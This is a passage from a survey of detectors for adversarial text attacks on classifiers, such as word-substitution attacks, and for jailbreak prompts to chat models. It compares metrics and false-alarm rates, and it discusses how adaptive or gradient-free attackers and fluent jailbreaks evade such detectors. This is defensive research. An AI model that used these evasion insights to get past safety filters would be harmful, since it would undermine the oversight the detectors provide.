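*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best later result known on Yoo and colleagues' altered texts. Its detector uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to tell which words in a sentence another model has replaced, rather than an OOD score. ELECTRA's training task is close to finding an attacker's substitutions, and Zhu and colleagues use the model without further training.

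RTD-Guard masks the five tokens that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be replacements, then runs the classifier on both the original and masked inputs. The score is the squared change in the probability of the class predicted for the original input. The default threshold is 0.09, or a change of 0.3 in that probability.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a technology story, and BERT labelled it "World" with a probability of 0.54. With the suspicious tokens masked, the probability of "Sci/Tech" was 0.96, so the probability of "World" fell to at most 0.04. That is a drop of at least 0.50, and the score is at least 0.25. A careful reader might also have noticed the change, because "leiter" is a German word.

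Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with RDE on IMDB, AG-News and Yelp, using BERT. Over the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, RTD-Guard's AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 0.989, while RDE's ranged from 0.944 to 0.980 when they re-ran it. RTD-Guard had the highest AUROC in eleven of the twelve. The exception was the TF-adj attack on IMDB, where RDE scored 0.980 and RTD-Guard 0.965. RTD-Guard's largest gain over RDE was against the PWWS attack on Yelp, where it scored 0.986 and RDE 0.944.

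The RTD-Guard paper's version of RDE did slightly worse than the original in most cases, but RTD-Guard still beats Yoo and colleagues' own figures in ten combinations, matches them in one and falls behind in one. It also doesn't need access to the classifier's embeddings, so it can protect a commercial model that returns only probabilities.

The Gaussian baseline failed again on Yelp, with an AUROC of 0.651 to 0.663, so the earlier result was not due to chance in a single run.

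Zhu and colleagues left out SST-2, the dataset on which the other detectors did worst. RTD-Guard may also do poorly on it, because masking five tokens would remove nearly a third of a typical 16-word review. Normal reviews could then lose the words that support their labels, and the detector would flag them.

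## Are adversarial texts a kind of out-of-distribution text?

A Gaussian score designed for images caught most of the altered IMDB reviews, so adversarial text might be one more kind of OOD text. If so, a single score would be enough to detect both. A tax question and a movie review with swapped words both depart from the training data, so a detector that measures the departure should flag both. Lee and colleagues built their image detector on this idea. Yoo and colleagues reason similarly that a model fitted only to the embeddings of normal texts should give a low probability to anything in a region that contained none of them.

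Chiang and Lee argue for distinguishing adversarial text from OOD text, because a system should try to repair attacked text but refuse to label OOD text. Developers can also learn from a detected attack that somebody is trying to break the system, which they can't learn from harmless OOD text such as a stray tax question.

How much this matters depends on the application. A company that mines reviews for customers' opinions would throw away both kinds of text, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. It still needs to know whether one score can catch both, and Chiang and Lee's measurements are relevant to that question.

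### Word counts and layers

Chiang and Lee used published BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News. For each classifier, they used the other two datasets and Yelp as OOD data. They usually had 500 adversarial texts from each of the four word-substitution attacks, but TF-adj fooled BERT so rarely that it produced only 40 for SST-2 and 172 for AG-News.

They first compared the words themselves. They represented each text as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, equal to the token's count multiplied by a weight that is larger for tokens found in fewer training texts. A text's score was the cosine similarity between its vector and the average vector of the training texts.

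In most combinations, OOD texts scored much lower than normal texts, but adversarial texts scored about the same as normal ones. The attacks changed less than 25% of the words, so most of each vector stayed the same. The score was also unreliable for OOD text, as IMDB reviews could be closer to the average news item than ordinary news items were, perhaps because a long text shares more words with any average. With SST-2 as the training data and news as the OOD data, the scores for all three kinds of text overlapped.

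Next, Chiang and Lee scored the embeddings at each of the 12 layers. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the front marker's embedding, using 4,000 training texts per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A text's score was its highest log-likelihood under any class. Because the classes share a covariance matrix, this score ranks texts exactly as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean does.

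OOD texts were already distinguishable at the first layer. Detection worked best at layer 2, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for the hardest pair of datasets. In deeper layers, some OOD texts became harder to detect. For the IMDB classifier, SST-2 and Yelp reviews came to resemble normal reviews, while news items remained distinct.

The pattern was nearly the reverse for adversarial texts. In the early layers, the score barely separated them from normal texts, whatever the attack. The AUROC rose abruptly at layer 10 and was usually highest at the last layer, where it was at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE.

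Chiang and Lee found this pattern on all three training datasets and with both BERT and RoBERTa. It also appeared, though less clearly, when they averaged the tokens' embeddings. Detection of TF-adj was poor on some datasets, which they attributed to the small number of texts. That is only a partial explanation, because a small sample can push an AUROC up as well as down.

Detectors such as TRUSTED average a text's embeddings over all layers. Given these results, about nine of the twelve layers in that average would show almost no sign of a word-substitution attack.

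### Why would a swapped synonym look normal until layer 10?

The way these attacks work suggests a reason for the pattern, though Chiang and Lee did not run an experiment to explain it. The early layers still reflect which words a text contains and how it is written. A restaurant review differs from a movie review in both, so it already looks unusual there. An attacked movie review keeps most of its original words, and the new words are near-synonyms, which tend to have similar vectors. Its subject, style and length hardly change.

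The last layers of a fine-tuned classifier mostly reflect the evidence for each class. The attack software tries many substitutions and keeps those that move the prediction, so it selects words whose effect grows through the network's layers. The logits are computed from the final embedding, so if the label has changed, that embedding must have crossed the boundary between two classes, even if the earlier layers look normal.

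The same account explains why some OOD texts later stop looking unusual. A glowing restaurant review contains clear evidence for "positive", so a sentiment classifier can come to treat it much like a glowing movie review. A news item offers little evidence for either label and still looks unusual.

If this is right, word swaps that don't flip the label should be hard to detect even in the last layer. Yoo and colleagues came close to testing this by adding failed attacks to the adversarial texts. Their density-based detector, RDE, did much worse on BAE and TF-adj, the attacks that fail most often. The test is imperfect because some failed attempts are almost identical to the original text.

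### Low confidence comes from stopping early

Chiang and Lee also compared the classifiers' top probabilities. These were mostly close to 1 for normal texts, but for adversarial texts they were spread between 1 and 1/K, the lowest possible value with K classes. OOD texts showed no consistent pattern. For example, the news classifier's top probabilities were quite high for SST-2 movie reviews, but other combinations of classifier and OOD texts produced much lower values.

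An attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel the text, at any confidence level. The low confidence is a side effect of the attacker's search, which stops as soon as the label changes.

Suppose a review's logit for "positive" is 4 higher than its logit for "negative", so the probability of "positive" is 0.98, and each swap reduces this difference by 1.5. After one, two and three swaps, the probability of "positive" is 0.92, 0.73 and 0.38. The third swap changes the label, so the attack stops, with the probability of "negative" at only 0.62. Since the last swap can move the difference at most 1.5 past zero, the probability of the new label can be at most 0.82.

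In a short review, a single word may express most of the opinion. If one swap reduced the difference by 6, the attack would stop there, with a top probability of 0.88. This may be one reason attacks on SST-2 are harder to detect than attacks on IMDB.

*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a detector based on two measures of uncertainty, gives two real examples. One attack changed "rock" to "trembles" in a text about the Super Bowl, and the classifier went from almost 100% sure of the original label to 57% sure of the wrong one. In a news item about Cisco, changing "company" to "firm" changed the prediction from the right label, with 71% confidence, to a wrong one, with 63%.

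Yin and colleagues then checked which attacks RDE catches. They measured the difference between the two highest class probabilities for texts altered by TextFooler and by the Pruthi misspelling attack. On average, the difference was small for the attacks RDE caught and larger for those it missed. Although RDE does not use these probabilities, it mostly catches texts close to the decision boundary.

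### A detector in two steps

Chiang and Lee turned their findings into a detector that sorts texts into normal, OOD and adversarial:

1. Score the text's layer-2 embedding. If it is too unlike the training texts, call the text OOD and stop.
2. Otherwise, look at the classifier's top probability. If it is low, call the text adversarial. If it is high, call it normal.

The order is important because the classifier is also unsure about some OOD texts. Checking confidence first would label those texts adversarial.

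The table gives the AUROC of the layer-2 check with BERT, counting both normal and adversarial texts as texts the check should let through.

| OOD data | IMDB classifier | SST-2 classifier | AG-News classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | – | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | – | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| Yelp | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Chiang and Lee describe the separation as almost perfect, which is fair for the sentiment classifiers but generous for the news classifier. RoBERTa did better, ranging from 0.92 to 1.00. Some of these pairs are also easy to separate for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as the difference in length between IMDB and SST-2 reviews.

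### Is the top probability as good as RDE?

For the second step, Chiang and Lee claim that using the top probability is simpler than Yoo and colleagues' approach and just as powerful. The next table compares their AUROC for BERT with the figures Yoo and colleagues reported for RDE. It leaves out TF-adj on SST-2, which has no RDE result.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Top probability | RDE |
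|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99% | 0.98 | 0.977 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 97% | 0.98 | 0.952 |
| IMDB | BAE | 64% | 0.97 | 0.969 |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 11% | 0.82 | 0.987 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96% | 0.90 | 0.877 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 87% | 0.88 | 0.866 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 61% | 0.75 | 0.810 |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 81% | 0.97 | 0.969 |
| AG-News | PWWS | 57% | 0.94 | 0.954 |
| AG-News | BAE | 14% | 0.89 | 0.969 |
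| AG-News | TF-adj | 5% | 0.88 | 0.975 |

The claim holds for TextFooler and PWWS, and for BAE on IMDB, but it looks wrong for TF-adj and for BAE on the other two datasets. The results for RoBERTa are similar, with 0.78 and 0.806 for BAE on SST-2, and 0.87 and 0.990 for TF-adj on IMDB.

However, the two columns use different normal texts, although both papers used the same published classifiers and collection of attacks. Yoo and colleagues drew their normal texts from the whole test set, including texts the classifier gets wrong. Chiang and Lee split the successful attacks in half, then took the altered texts from one half and the originals from the other. They added originals of failed attacks only if they didn't have enough texts.

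This choice helps a score based on confidence, because the classifier labels all of Chiang and Lee's normal texts correctly. But it hurts the score when an attack rarely succeeds, because the originals of its successes are unusually easy to flip. BAE succeeded on 14% of news items, or about 1,000 of them, which is just enough for 500 altered texts and 500 originals. Those 500 "normal" items were probably close to the classifier's decision boundary before the attack, so their top probabilities would have been low too. The claim fails mainly for attacks with low success rates, which is consistent with this explanation.

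Yin and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they computed both scores on the same texts and chose the normal texts at random. The table gives AUROC for BERT on two of their four attacks. SNLI is the collection of premise and hypothesis pairs.

| Dataset | TextFooler, top probability | TextFooler, RDE | BAE, top probability | BAE, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.880 | 0.865 | 0.790 | 0.793 |
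| AG-News | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| Yelp | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.891 |
| SNLI | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.768 |

On news items altered by BAE, the top probability scores 0.960 here, compared with 0.89 in Chiang and Lee's test, and the gap to RDE almost disappears. The gap also disappears for BAE on SST-2. Across all four attacks, two of which alter characters, the top probability has a higher AUROC than RDE in 11 of 16 cases. The two methods differ by at most 0.02 except on SNLI, where each is clearly better on some attacks.

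Yin and colleagues suggest that density scores computed separately for each class may only approximate the softmax probabilities. That would explain why RDE, which needs the embeddings and a fitted model, adds so little to the probabilities the classifier already produces.

The Yelp comparison may understate RDE, which scored 0.896 against TextFooler there but 0.964 in Yoo and colleagues' own test. Yin and colleagues also did not test TF-adj or IMDB, so the largest gap in the first comparison, 0.82 against 0.987, has not been checked on matching texts. The choice of normal reviews probably explains part of that gap, since TF-adj succeeded on only 11% of them.

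BAE attacks on SST-2 are hard to detect with either score, possibly because many of the altered reviews aren't adversarial. Yin and colleagues paid people to label altered reviews as positive or negative. The sentiment had flipped in 59.7% of the BAE texts their detector missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. One attack changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen" in a comment on new movies. A classifier that confidently labels the result negative is correct, so a detector shouldn't be expected to flag it.

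### How well do the two steps work together?

Chiang and Lee scored the confidence check as if the layer-2 check had already removed every OOD text. They also tested the complete system with BERT. For this test, they set each threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores for held-out normal texts, without using any OOD or adversarial examples. Each check should therefore wrongly flag about 5% of normal texts, and the two together up to about 10%.

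The table shows the percentage of all texts that the system put in the correct group. Each range covers the three OOD datasets. With three groups of equal size, random guessing would give 33%.

| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.1–91.4 | 76.2–80.9 | 74.7–82.3 |
| PWWS | 80.8–90.9 | 71.4–76.0 | 66.1–74.4 |
| BAE | 78.4–89.0 | 61.8–67.1 | 53.3–63.4 |
| TF-adj | 63.4–72.2 | 85.0–91.8 | 55.3–70.4 |

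The system works well on IMDB except against TF-adj, and much less well elsewhere. The highest figure, 91.8% for TF-adj on SST-2, means little because that test had only 40 adversarial texts. If the test also had 500 normal and 500 OOD texts, a system that missed every attack could still reach 96%.

The lowest figure, 53.3%, is for the news classifier with BAE attacks and Yelp reviews. When the system passed 90% of the normal news items, it put only about 35% of the other texts in the right group. The AUROCs for the same texts were 0.87 for the layer-2 check and 0.89 for the confidence check, so a system can be weak even when its separate steps have respectable scores. This is partly because errors in the first step carry over. If an OOD text gets past the layer-2 check, the system labels it "normal" if the classifier is confident and "adversarial" if it isn't.

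### One score or two?

The evidence supports using separate scores for OOD texts and adversarial texts when the attacks substitute words and stop once the label changes. Embeddings from layer 2 are good at detecting text from other datasets but nearly useless for detecting these attacks. The last layer detects the attacks much better but misses some OOD texts, so a developer who relies on either layer alone will miss many anomalies of one kind.

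The same formula works for both kinds of anomaly if it is applied at different layers, so a weaker version of the single-score position can still be defended. Lee and colleagues' image detector combined distances from several layers, and it too needed different weights for different anomalies. Chiang and Lee did not compare their system with a combination of layers, so their experiment does not rule out a single score that combines them.

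The separation may be less neat than the two-step detector implies, partly because all of the OOD texts came from other datasets. A request for an intent that a banking assistant doesn't have looks much like an ordinary request, and early layers might not single it out. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, new categories from the same news source became much easier to detect after fine-tuning had reshaped the embeddings around the classes. OOD texts of this kind might therefore resemble adversarial texts, looking normal in the early layers and unusual only in the last ones.

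An ordinary review with mixed opinions may get the same low top probability as an attacked one. Chiang and Lee left misclassified texts out of their normal set, so their test doesn't show how often the confidence check would mistake a hard review for an attack. A system could reasonably withhold its label in both cases, but it shouldn't report tampering on that basis.

The layer-by-layer pattern is also untested on misspellings and fixed triggers. A misspelling often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which could make it detectable in the first layers. The classifier's top probability did detect misspellings in Yin and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC between 0.826 and 0.973 on datasets other than SNLI. But this method depends on the attacker stopping near the decision boundary, and an attacker who keeps searching can push the text well past it.

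## Would the reported results hold in use and against an informed attacker?

On RoBERTa classifiers, the depth-based detector LAROUSSE has an average AUROC of 0.934. Colombo and colleagues report that when it catches 90% of attacks, it also flags 29% of normal texts. Suppose a company runs it on 10,000 reviews, 100 of which are attacks. The detector would catch 90 attacks but also flag 2,871 normal reviews, so only about 3% of the flagged reviews would be attacks.

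The share of flags that are right is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

The table applies this to 10,000 inputs, with the same detector and threshold throughout.

| Attacks among the inputs | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,450 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2,610 | 26% |
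| 100 | 90 | 2,871 | 3% |
| 10 | 9 | 2,897 | 0.3% |

The first row resembles the published tests, in which about half the texts are attacks. Yoo and colleagues say real attacks are rare, so the lower rows are probably closer to ordinary use.

If the company discards every flagged review, it loses 29% of its genuine reviews to remove 90 fakes. If an employee instead spends a minute checking each flagged review, finding the 90 fakes takes about 49 hours. That is less than the 167 hours needed to read all 10,000 reviews, but the protection still depends on manual work.

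Many results for other detectors use a stricter threshold, with a 10% false alarm rate, which Zhu and colleagues call a "low false-alarm constraint". If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, that rate still produces 990 false alarms, so even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only 9%. A detector that caught 90 of the attacks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% for half its flags to be right. Yoo and colleagues also used 10%, but they say the threshold should depend on how much safety matters in the application and the standard should rise as research progresses.

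Detectors that learn from attacks may achieve lower false alarm rates. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports a rate of about 2% for a detector trained together with the classifier. If such a detector caught 90 of the 100 attacks, its precision would be about 31%. However, it isn't an OOD score, so this result is only weak evidence of what distance or depth scores can achieve.

### How an AUROC of 0.93 hides the false alarms

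AUROC compares one attack with one normal text at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would choose.

Two hypothetical detectors illustrate the second problem. Detector A scores 86% of attacks higher than every normal text, and the scores of the other 14% are scattered randomly among those of the normal texts. Its AUROC is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.93. To catch 90% of attacks, the threshold must be low enough to flag 4 of the remaining 14 percentage points, which also flags 4/14, or 29%, of normal texts.

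With detector B, 86% of normal texts score lower than every attack, and the other 14% are scattered among the attacks. Its AUROC is also 0.93. Catching 90% of attacks means flagging 90% of those 14%, or about 13% of normal texts. But if catching 86% of attacks is enough, detector A can do it with no false alarms, while detector B would still flag 12% of normal texts. Which detector is better depends on the threshold, so AUROC can't be used to choose between them.

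Real detectors show the same thing on a smaller scale. On AG-News, LAROUSSE has a slightly higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings (0.928 compared with 0.925), but it raises more false alarms when both catch 90% of attacks (39.8% compared with 37.2%). Colombo and colleagues point out that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, and that a small change in AUROC or the false-alarm rate can accompany a large change in the other. They recommend comparing detectors on several measures.

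The LAROUSSE paper also describes its detector as "ready-to-use in production", which is hard to reconcile with the detector's error rates. Averaged by dataset, its false alarm rate is 14.5% on IMDB, 39.8% on AG-News and 42.8% on SST-2. Even with the best threshold for each test, LAROUSSE misjudges 17.9% of texts on average with RoBERTa, whereas flagging nothing would misjudge only 1% of inputs if 1% were attacks.

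### What goes into the tests

In their main tests, Yoo et al. and Colombo et al. kept only successful attacks and took the normal texts from a separate group, so they could choose the ratio of altered to normal texts. In Yoo et al.'s second design, the normal texts and the originals for the attacks came from the same group, so an attack that rarely succeeded contributed few altered texts.

The false alarm rate at 90% detection has a practical flaw in either design, because finding the threshold requires attacked texts, which a developer normally doesn't have. The developer can set a threshold on normal texts alone, as Chiang and Lee did, but then can't choose the detection rate. With BERT, LAROUSSE has to flag 8% of normal texts to catch 90% of TF-adj attacks and 69% to catch 90% of Pruthi attacks. A single threshold that catches at least 90% of each would therefore flag 69% of normal texts.

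The threshold may also behave differently on the next batch of normal texts. LAROUSSE's false alarm rate varied widely even between random samples from one dataset. A company's reviews change over time as new products and slang appear, and none of these tests measures the effect of such changes.

Some false alarms may be useful, because withholding a wrong label helps even if nobody tampered with the text. Yoo and colleagues' normal texts include the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and BERT gets 8.1% of IMDB reviews wrong. Such reviews often lie near the boundary between classes, where attacked reviews also tend to be. If the detector flagged all of them, they would make up about four-fifths of a 10% false alarm rate. The real share could be much smaller, but a developer would want to know it. Chiang and Lee instead removed the misclassified texts, but a system in use can't do that before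 it runs the detector.

Normal texts in these tests are also unedited, while every attacked text has been through editing software. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows how a similar design can mislead in a different task, detecting AI-written text. Earlier tests of those detectors mostly altered only the machine-written texts, although people routinely run their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. When only machine text had one type of invisible edit, the detectors' AUROC appeared to improve, but they flagged up to 98% of human documents with the same edit.

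The comparison is loose, because invisible edits differ from synonym swaps. But a detector that reacts to unusual wording might also flag a reviewer who simply uses uncommon words. A fair test would include normal reviews in which the writer, or their software, had changed a few words for innocent reasons.

### Failed attacks and unequal numbers

Leaving out failed attacks makes sense if the only aim is to prevent wrong labels. But a company that wants to know what its customers think also needs to detect failed attacks, because they still aren't customers' opinions.

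When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, their detector RDE did much worse on the BAE and TF-adj attacks, though it usually still outperformed the plain Gaussian score, MLE, by a wide margin. The results for TextFooler and PWWS, which fail less often, changed little.

This result has an upside. A failed attack is an edit that doesn't change the classifier's label, much like an innocent rewording. If RDE barely separates such edits from normal text, it probably won't raise many extra false alarms when people polish their own reviews.

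The tests score each text on its own, so they don't measure whether a detector could notice an attack from its series of queries. With BERT on IMDB, TextFooler made an average of 558 queries to the classifier for each review, and PWWS made 1,681. An attacker who had to search through the company's own system would send it hundreds of versions of one review, which might be easier to notice together than one at a time.

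To see the effect of unequal numbers, one can compare Yoo and colleagues' two test designs. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attacks caught (the recall):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows RDE's results with BERT for three attacks with low or moderate success rates. The threshold flags 10% of normal texts. Precision here is calculated from the other two columns.

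| Dataset and attack | Test design | AUROC | Attacks caught | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TF-adj | equal numbers | 0.987 | 98.8% | 95.0% | 91% |
| IMDB, TF-adj | one group | 0.986 | 98.8% | 73.7% | 59% |
| AG-News, BAE | equal numbers | 0.969 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 91% |
| AG-News, BAE | one group | 0.962 | 94.0% | 69.9% | 56% |
| AG-News, TF-adj | equal numbers | 0.975 | 98.2% | 95.4% | 93% |
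| AG-News, TF-adj | one group | 0.966 | 96.6% | 47.4% | 31% |

The AUROC and the share of attacks caught barely change, while precision on the last pair falls from 93% to 31%. Precision falls because the detector has many more normal texts to flag by mistake, not because it has become worse at telling attacks from normal texts. Even in that test, TF-adj succeeded on 5% of news items, several times the share in the example of 100 attacks in 10,000.

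Later work has kept much of this design. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, leave out failed attacks and train their detector on equal numbers of normal and attacked texts. The detector hides important words one at a time, measures how far the text's embedding moves, and passes the measurements to a small network. With the best way of choosing words, its accuracy averages 88.5% over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. If its error rate were the same on normal and attacked texts, then in a set of 9,900 normal and 100 attacked texts it would raise about 1,140 false alarms, and about 7% of the texts it flagged would be attacks.

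Tuck and Verma test whether a detector trained on one attack catches another, which matters in use. It mostly does, but F1 fell from 0.943 to 0.649 when they trained the detector on DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, and tested it on BERT-Attack, which replaces words. No other change of attack, dataset or classifier lowered F1 by more than 0.07.

### An attacker who takes the detector into account

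All the attacks so far targeted only the classifier. Yoo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows what kind of detector is in use but lacks full access to the model's parameters. They simulated this attacker by strengthening TextFooler and PWWS and running both on IMDB. The table gives the AUROC for the ordinary attack, then for the stronger one.

| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
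|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.761 → 0.817 |
| FGWS (word frequency) | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.936 → 0.953 |
| MLE (plain Gaussian) | 0.945 → 0.930 | 0.940 → 0.904 | 0.924 → 0.907 | 0.933 → 0.901 |
| RDE | 0.977 → 0.947 | 0.986 → 0.929 | 0.952 → 0.924 | 0.972 → 0.920 |

The paper reports that MLE loses 0.015 to 0.036 of AUROC and RDE loses 0.028 to 0.052. The loss of 0.050 it gives for RDE with RoBERTa and TextFooler seems to be a misprint, because the AUROCs it lists differ by 0.057.

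RDE's scores drop more than MLE's but remain higher in all four columns. RDE no longer beats every other detector, since FGWS outperforms it on PWWS with RoBERTa.

With RoBERTa and TextFooler, the stronger attacks lower RDE's AUROC by 5.7 points. The chance that a normal review looks more suspicious than an attacked one therefore rises about fivefold, from 1.4% to 7.1%. Yoo and colleagues don't report how many of the stronger attacks RDE catches at a 10% false alarm rate, so the drop in detection at that rate could be larger or smaller than the AUROC suggests.

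Perplexity and FGWS improve because the stronger attacks alter more words, which leaves more odd or rare wording to find. This doesn't make them safe against informed attackers in general, because the attacker in this experiment targeted detectors that use embeddings. An attacker targeting perplexity would make different choices, and perplexity already does poorly against BAE, which isn't designed to evade it.

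The stronger attacks also need more queries. For TextFooler against RoBERTa, the average rose from 625 to 786 per text, or by about a quarter. That would matter if the system limited queries, but it would hardly stop a determined attacker.

The defender can recover some of the loss. Yoo and colleagues retrained the classifier to be less sure of its answers on 80 ordinary attacked texts, in five steps of 16 texts each. RDE's AUROC against the stronger attacks then rose to between 0.942 and 0.956, recovering roughly 30% to 60% of the loss. RoBERTa's accuracy on normal text hardly changed, from 95.1% to 95.2%.

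This is encouraging, because the retraining used none of the stronger attacks. But it does need examples of ordinary attacks, and part of RDE's appeal was that it needed no attacked texts. Yoo and colleagues don't report what happens when the attacker responds to the retrained classifier.

Yoo and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the model's parameters can easily evade RDE. To approximate this attacker, they strengthened the attacks further and measured the quality of the resulting texts, which had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity and were less similar to the originals. They conclude that human readers, or detectors that don't use the classifier's embeddings, could catch these texts.

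That is a problem for an attacker who needs the text to pass as an ordinary review. It matters less when a spammer's readers don't care about grammar, or when a site's software counts reviews before anyone reads them. The experiment also tests only one approximation of a fully informed attacker, so it doesn't rule out a less clumsy attack that works as well. Early detectors for adversarial images also looked good until researchers showed that an attacker with even partial knowledge of a detector could easily defeat it.

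### Does a score without gradients protect the detector?

LAROUSSE, by Colombo and colleagues, offers a different kind of protection because its score has no useful gradient. A gradient is the rate at which a score changes as its input changes, and an attacker who can compute it knows which way to change the input. LAROUSSE's score depends only on which side of 10,000 cuts an embedding falls, so it stays constant until the embedding crosses a cut, then jumps. The Mahalanobis distance and GPT-2's perplexity do have gradients, because they change smoothly with the vectors they are computed from.

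The paper describes this as a source of "security guarantees" against attackers who use gradients. That narrow claim is reasonable, because an attacker can't follow a gradient that is zero almost everywhere. But many attacks on text don't use gradients, so jumps in the score don't stop them. As Zhu and colleagues explain, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE query the classifier and try out substitutes. IGA, another of the nine attacks in Colombo and colleagues' own benchmark, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful edits and varies them.

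Yoo and colleagues' adaptive attacker also lacked full access to the model's parameters, but it still lowered RDE's AUROC in every test. LAROUSSE computes its score from the same final embedding as RDE, so its AUROC would probably fall too. The size of the drop is hard to guess, because LAROUSSE uses depth where RDE uses Gaussian likelihood, and the two respond differently to the same change in the embedding.

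Colombo and colleagues didn't run the experiment that could settle this. In an appendix, they call attacking LAROUSSE "a quite challenging research question" and leave it to future work. Zhu and colleagues' main results for RTD-Guard, the newer detector that looks for replaced words, have a similar limit. They come from attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues published in 2022, and those attacks couldn't have been designed to evade a detector from 2026.

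## Do these methods catch adversarial prompts to chat models?

A movie-review classifier should reject a tax question, but a chat model should answer it. People ask chat models about almost any topic, so an unfamiliar subject is a poor sign of an attack.

Attacks on chat models also differ from attacks on classifiers. A jailbreak prompt is meant to make a chat model produce something it was trained to refuse. The prompt can be any length and, unlike the output of a word-substitution attack, doesn't have to resemble an earlier text. It succeeds if the model gives a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label. A chat model has no fixed list of classes, so a detector can't check the probability of the top class.

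Five recent papers propose detectors for adversarial prompts. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) fits its detector, T3, only to acceptable prompts, so T3 is an OOD detector in the strict sense. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) also fits an anomaly score to harmless prompts, but computes it from features learned partly from harmful ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) covers models that read images as well as text, and compares each input with both harmless and malicious examples. The last two papers train classifiers on labelled jailbreaks. *CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) uses the words of the prompt, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) uses the model's internal activations.

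A classifier trained on known jailbreaks may miss new kinds. A detector fitted only to acceptable prompts needs no examples of attacks, but it measures how unusual a prompt is, so it may flag unusual prompts that are harmless.

### Perplexity filters and garbled prompts

Some early jailbreaks added a string of seemingly random tokens to a harmful request. A language model assigns such strings a very low probability, so a filter that flags high-perplexity prompts can catch them. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 10 and the attacker adds 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to √(10 × 10,000), or 316. If the request has 380 tokens instead, the same string raises the perplexity only to 14, so a filter would work better if it checked short stretches of text separately.

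Ganguly and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues' 2023 work on perplexity filtering as an example of applying OOD ideas to chat-model safety. Many later attacks use fluent English, often written by another language model. Farzam and colleagues say that standard heuristics struggle with fluent jailbreaks, but their main experiments don't include a perplexity filter, so they don't show how many of these jailbreaks such a filter would miss.

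A perplexity filter would probably miss many adversarial prompts, since GPT-2's perplexity did poorly at detecting word swaps chosen by a language model. A fluent jailbreak could easily have lower perplexity than a harmless question with typos or rare names.

### Fitting a detector to safe prompts

T3 compares each new prompt with a reference set of safe ones. Its training data is about 40,000 prompts from public instruction collections, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. It works in four steps:

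1. Turn each prompt into three embeddings with three general-purpose text encoders, and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Draw a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its *k* nearest safe neighbours. Record whether the new prompt falls inside any ball ("precision") and how many balls contain it ("density").
3. Draw a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested. Record whether the ball contains any safe reference prompt ("coverage") and what share of them it contains ("recall").
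4. Collect the 12 numbers, four per encoder, and measure how unusual the combination is for a safe prompt. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are "by definition" out-of-distribution because they must deviate from natural language. Their own results make this doubtful. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that they describe as direct attacks, seven of the nine older OOD methods they adapted had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that these methods tended to rate the harmful requests as more normal than the safe ones.

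T3 may avoid this because its last step can flag unusual values in either direction. The paper explains this using the concept of a typical set. If an embedding has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, nearly all points lie at a distance of about 32 from the mean. A point at the mean has the highest probability density but is far from typical samples. A prompt can therefore be suspicious because its embedding is too close to the mean, as well as too far from it.

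### T3's results on harmful prompts

The paper defines its false positive rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The published numbers fit the reverse definition, which is the share of harmful prompts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test on OR-Bench with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, one version of T3 has a rate of 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Several weak methods also have an F1 of 0.8333 on this test, which is the score for accepting every prompt if "safe" is the positive class.

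In the next table, these rates are therefore interpreted as the share of harmful prompts a detector misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts pass. PolyGuard is a safety classifier trained to recognise harmful content.

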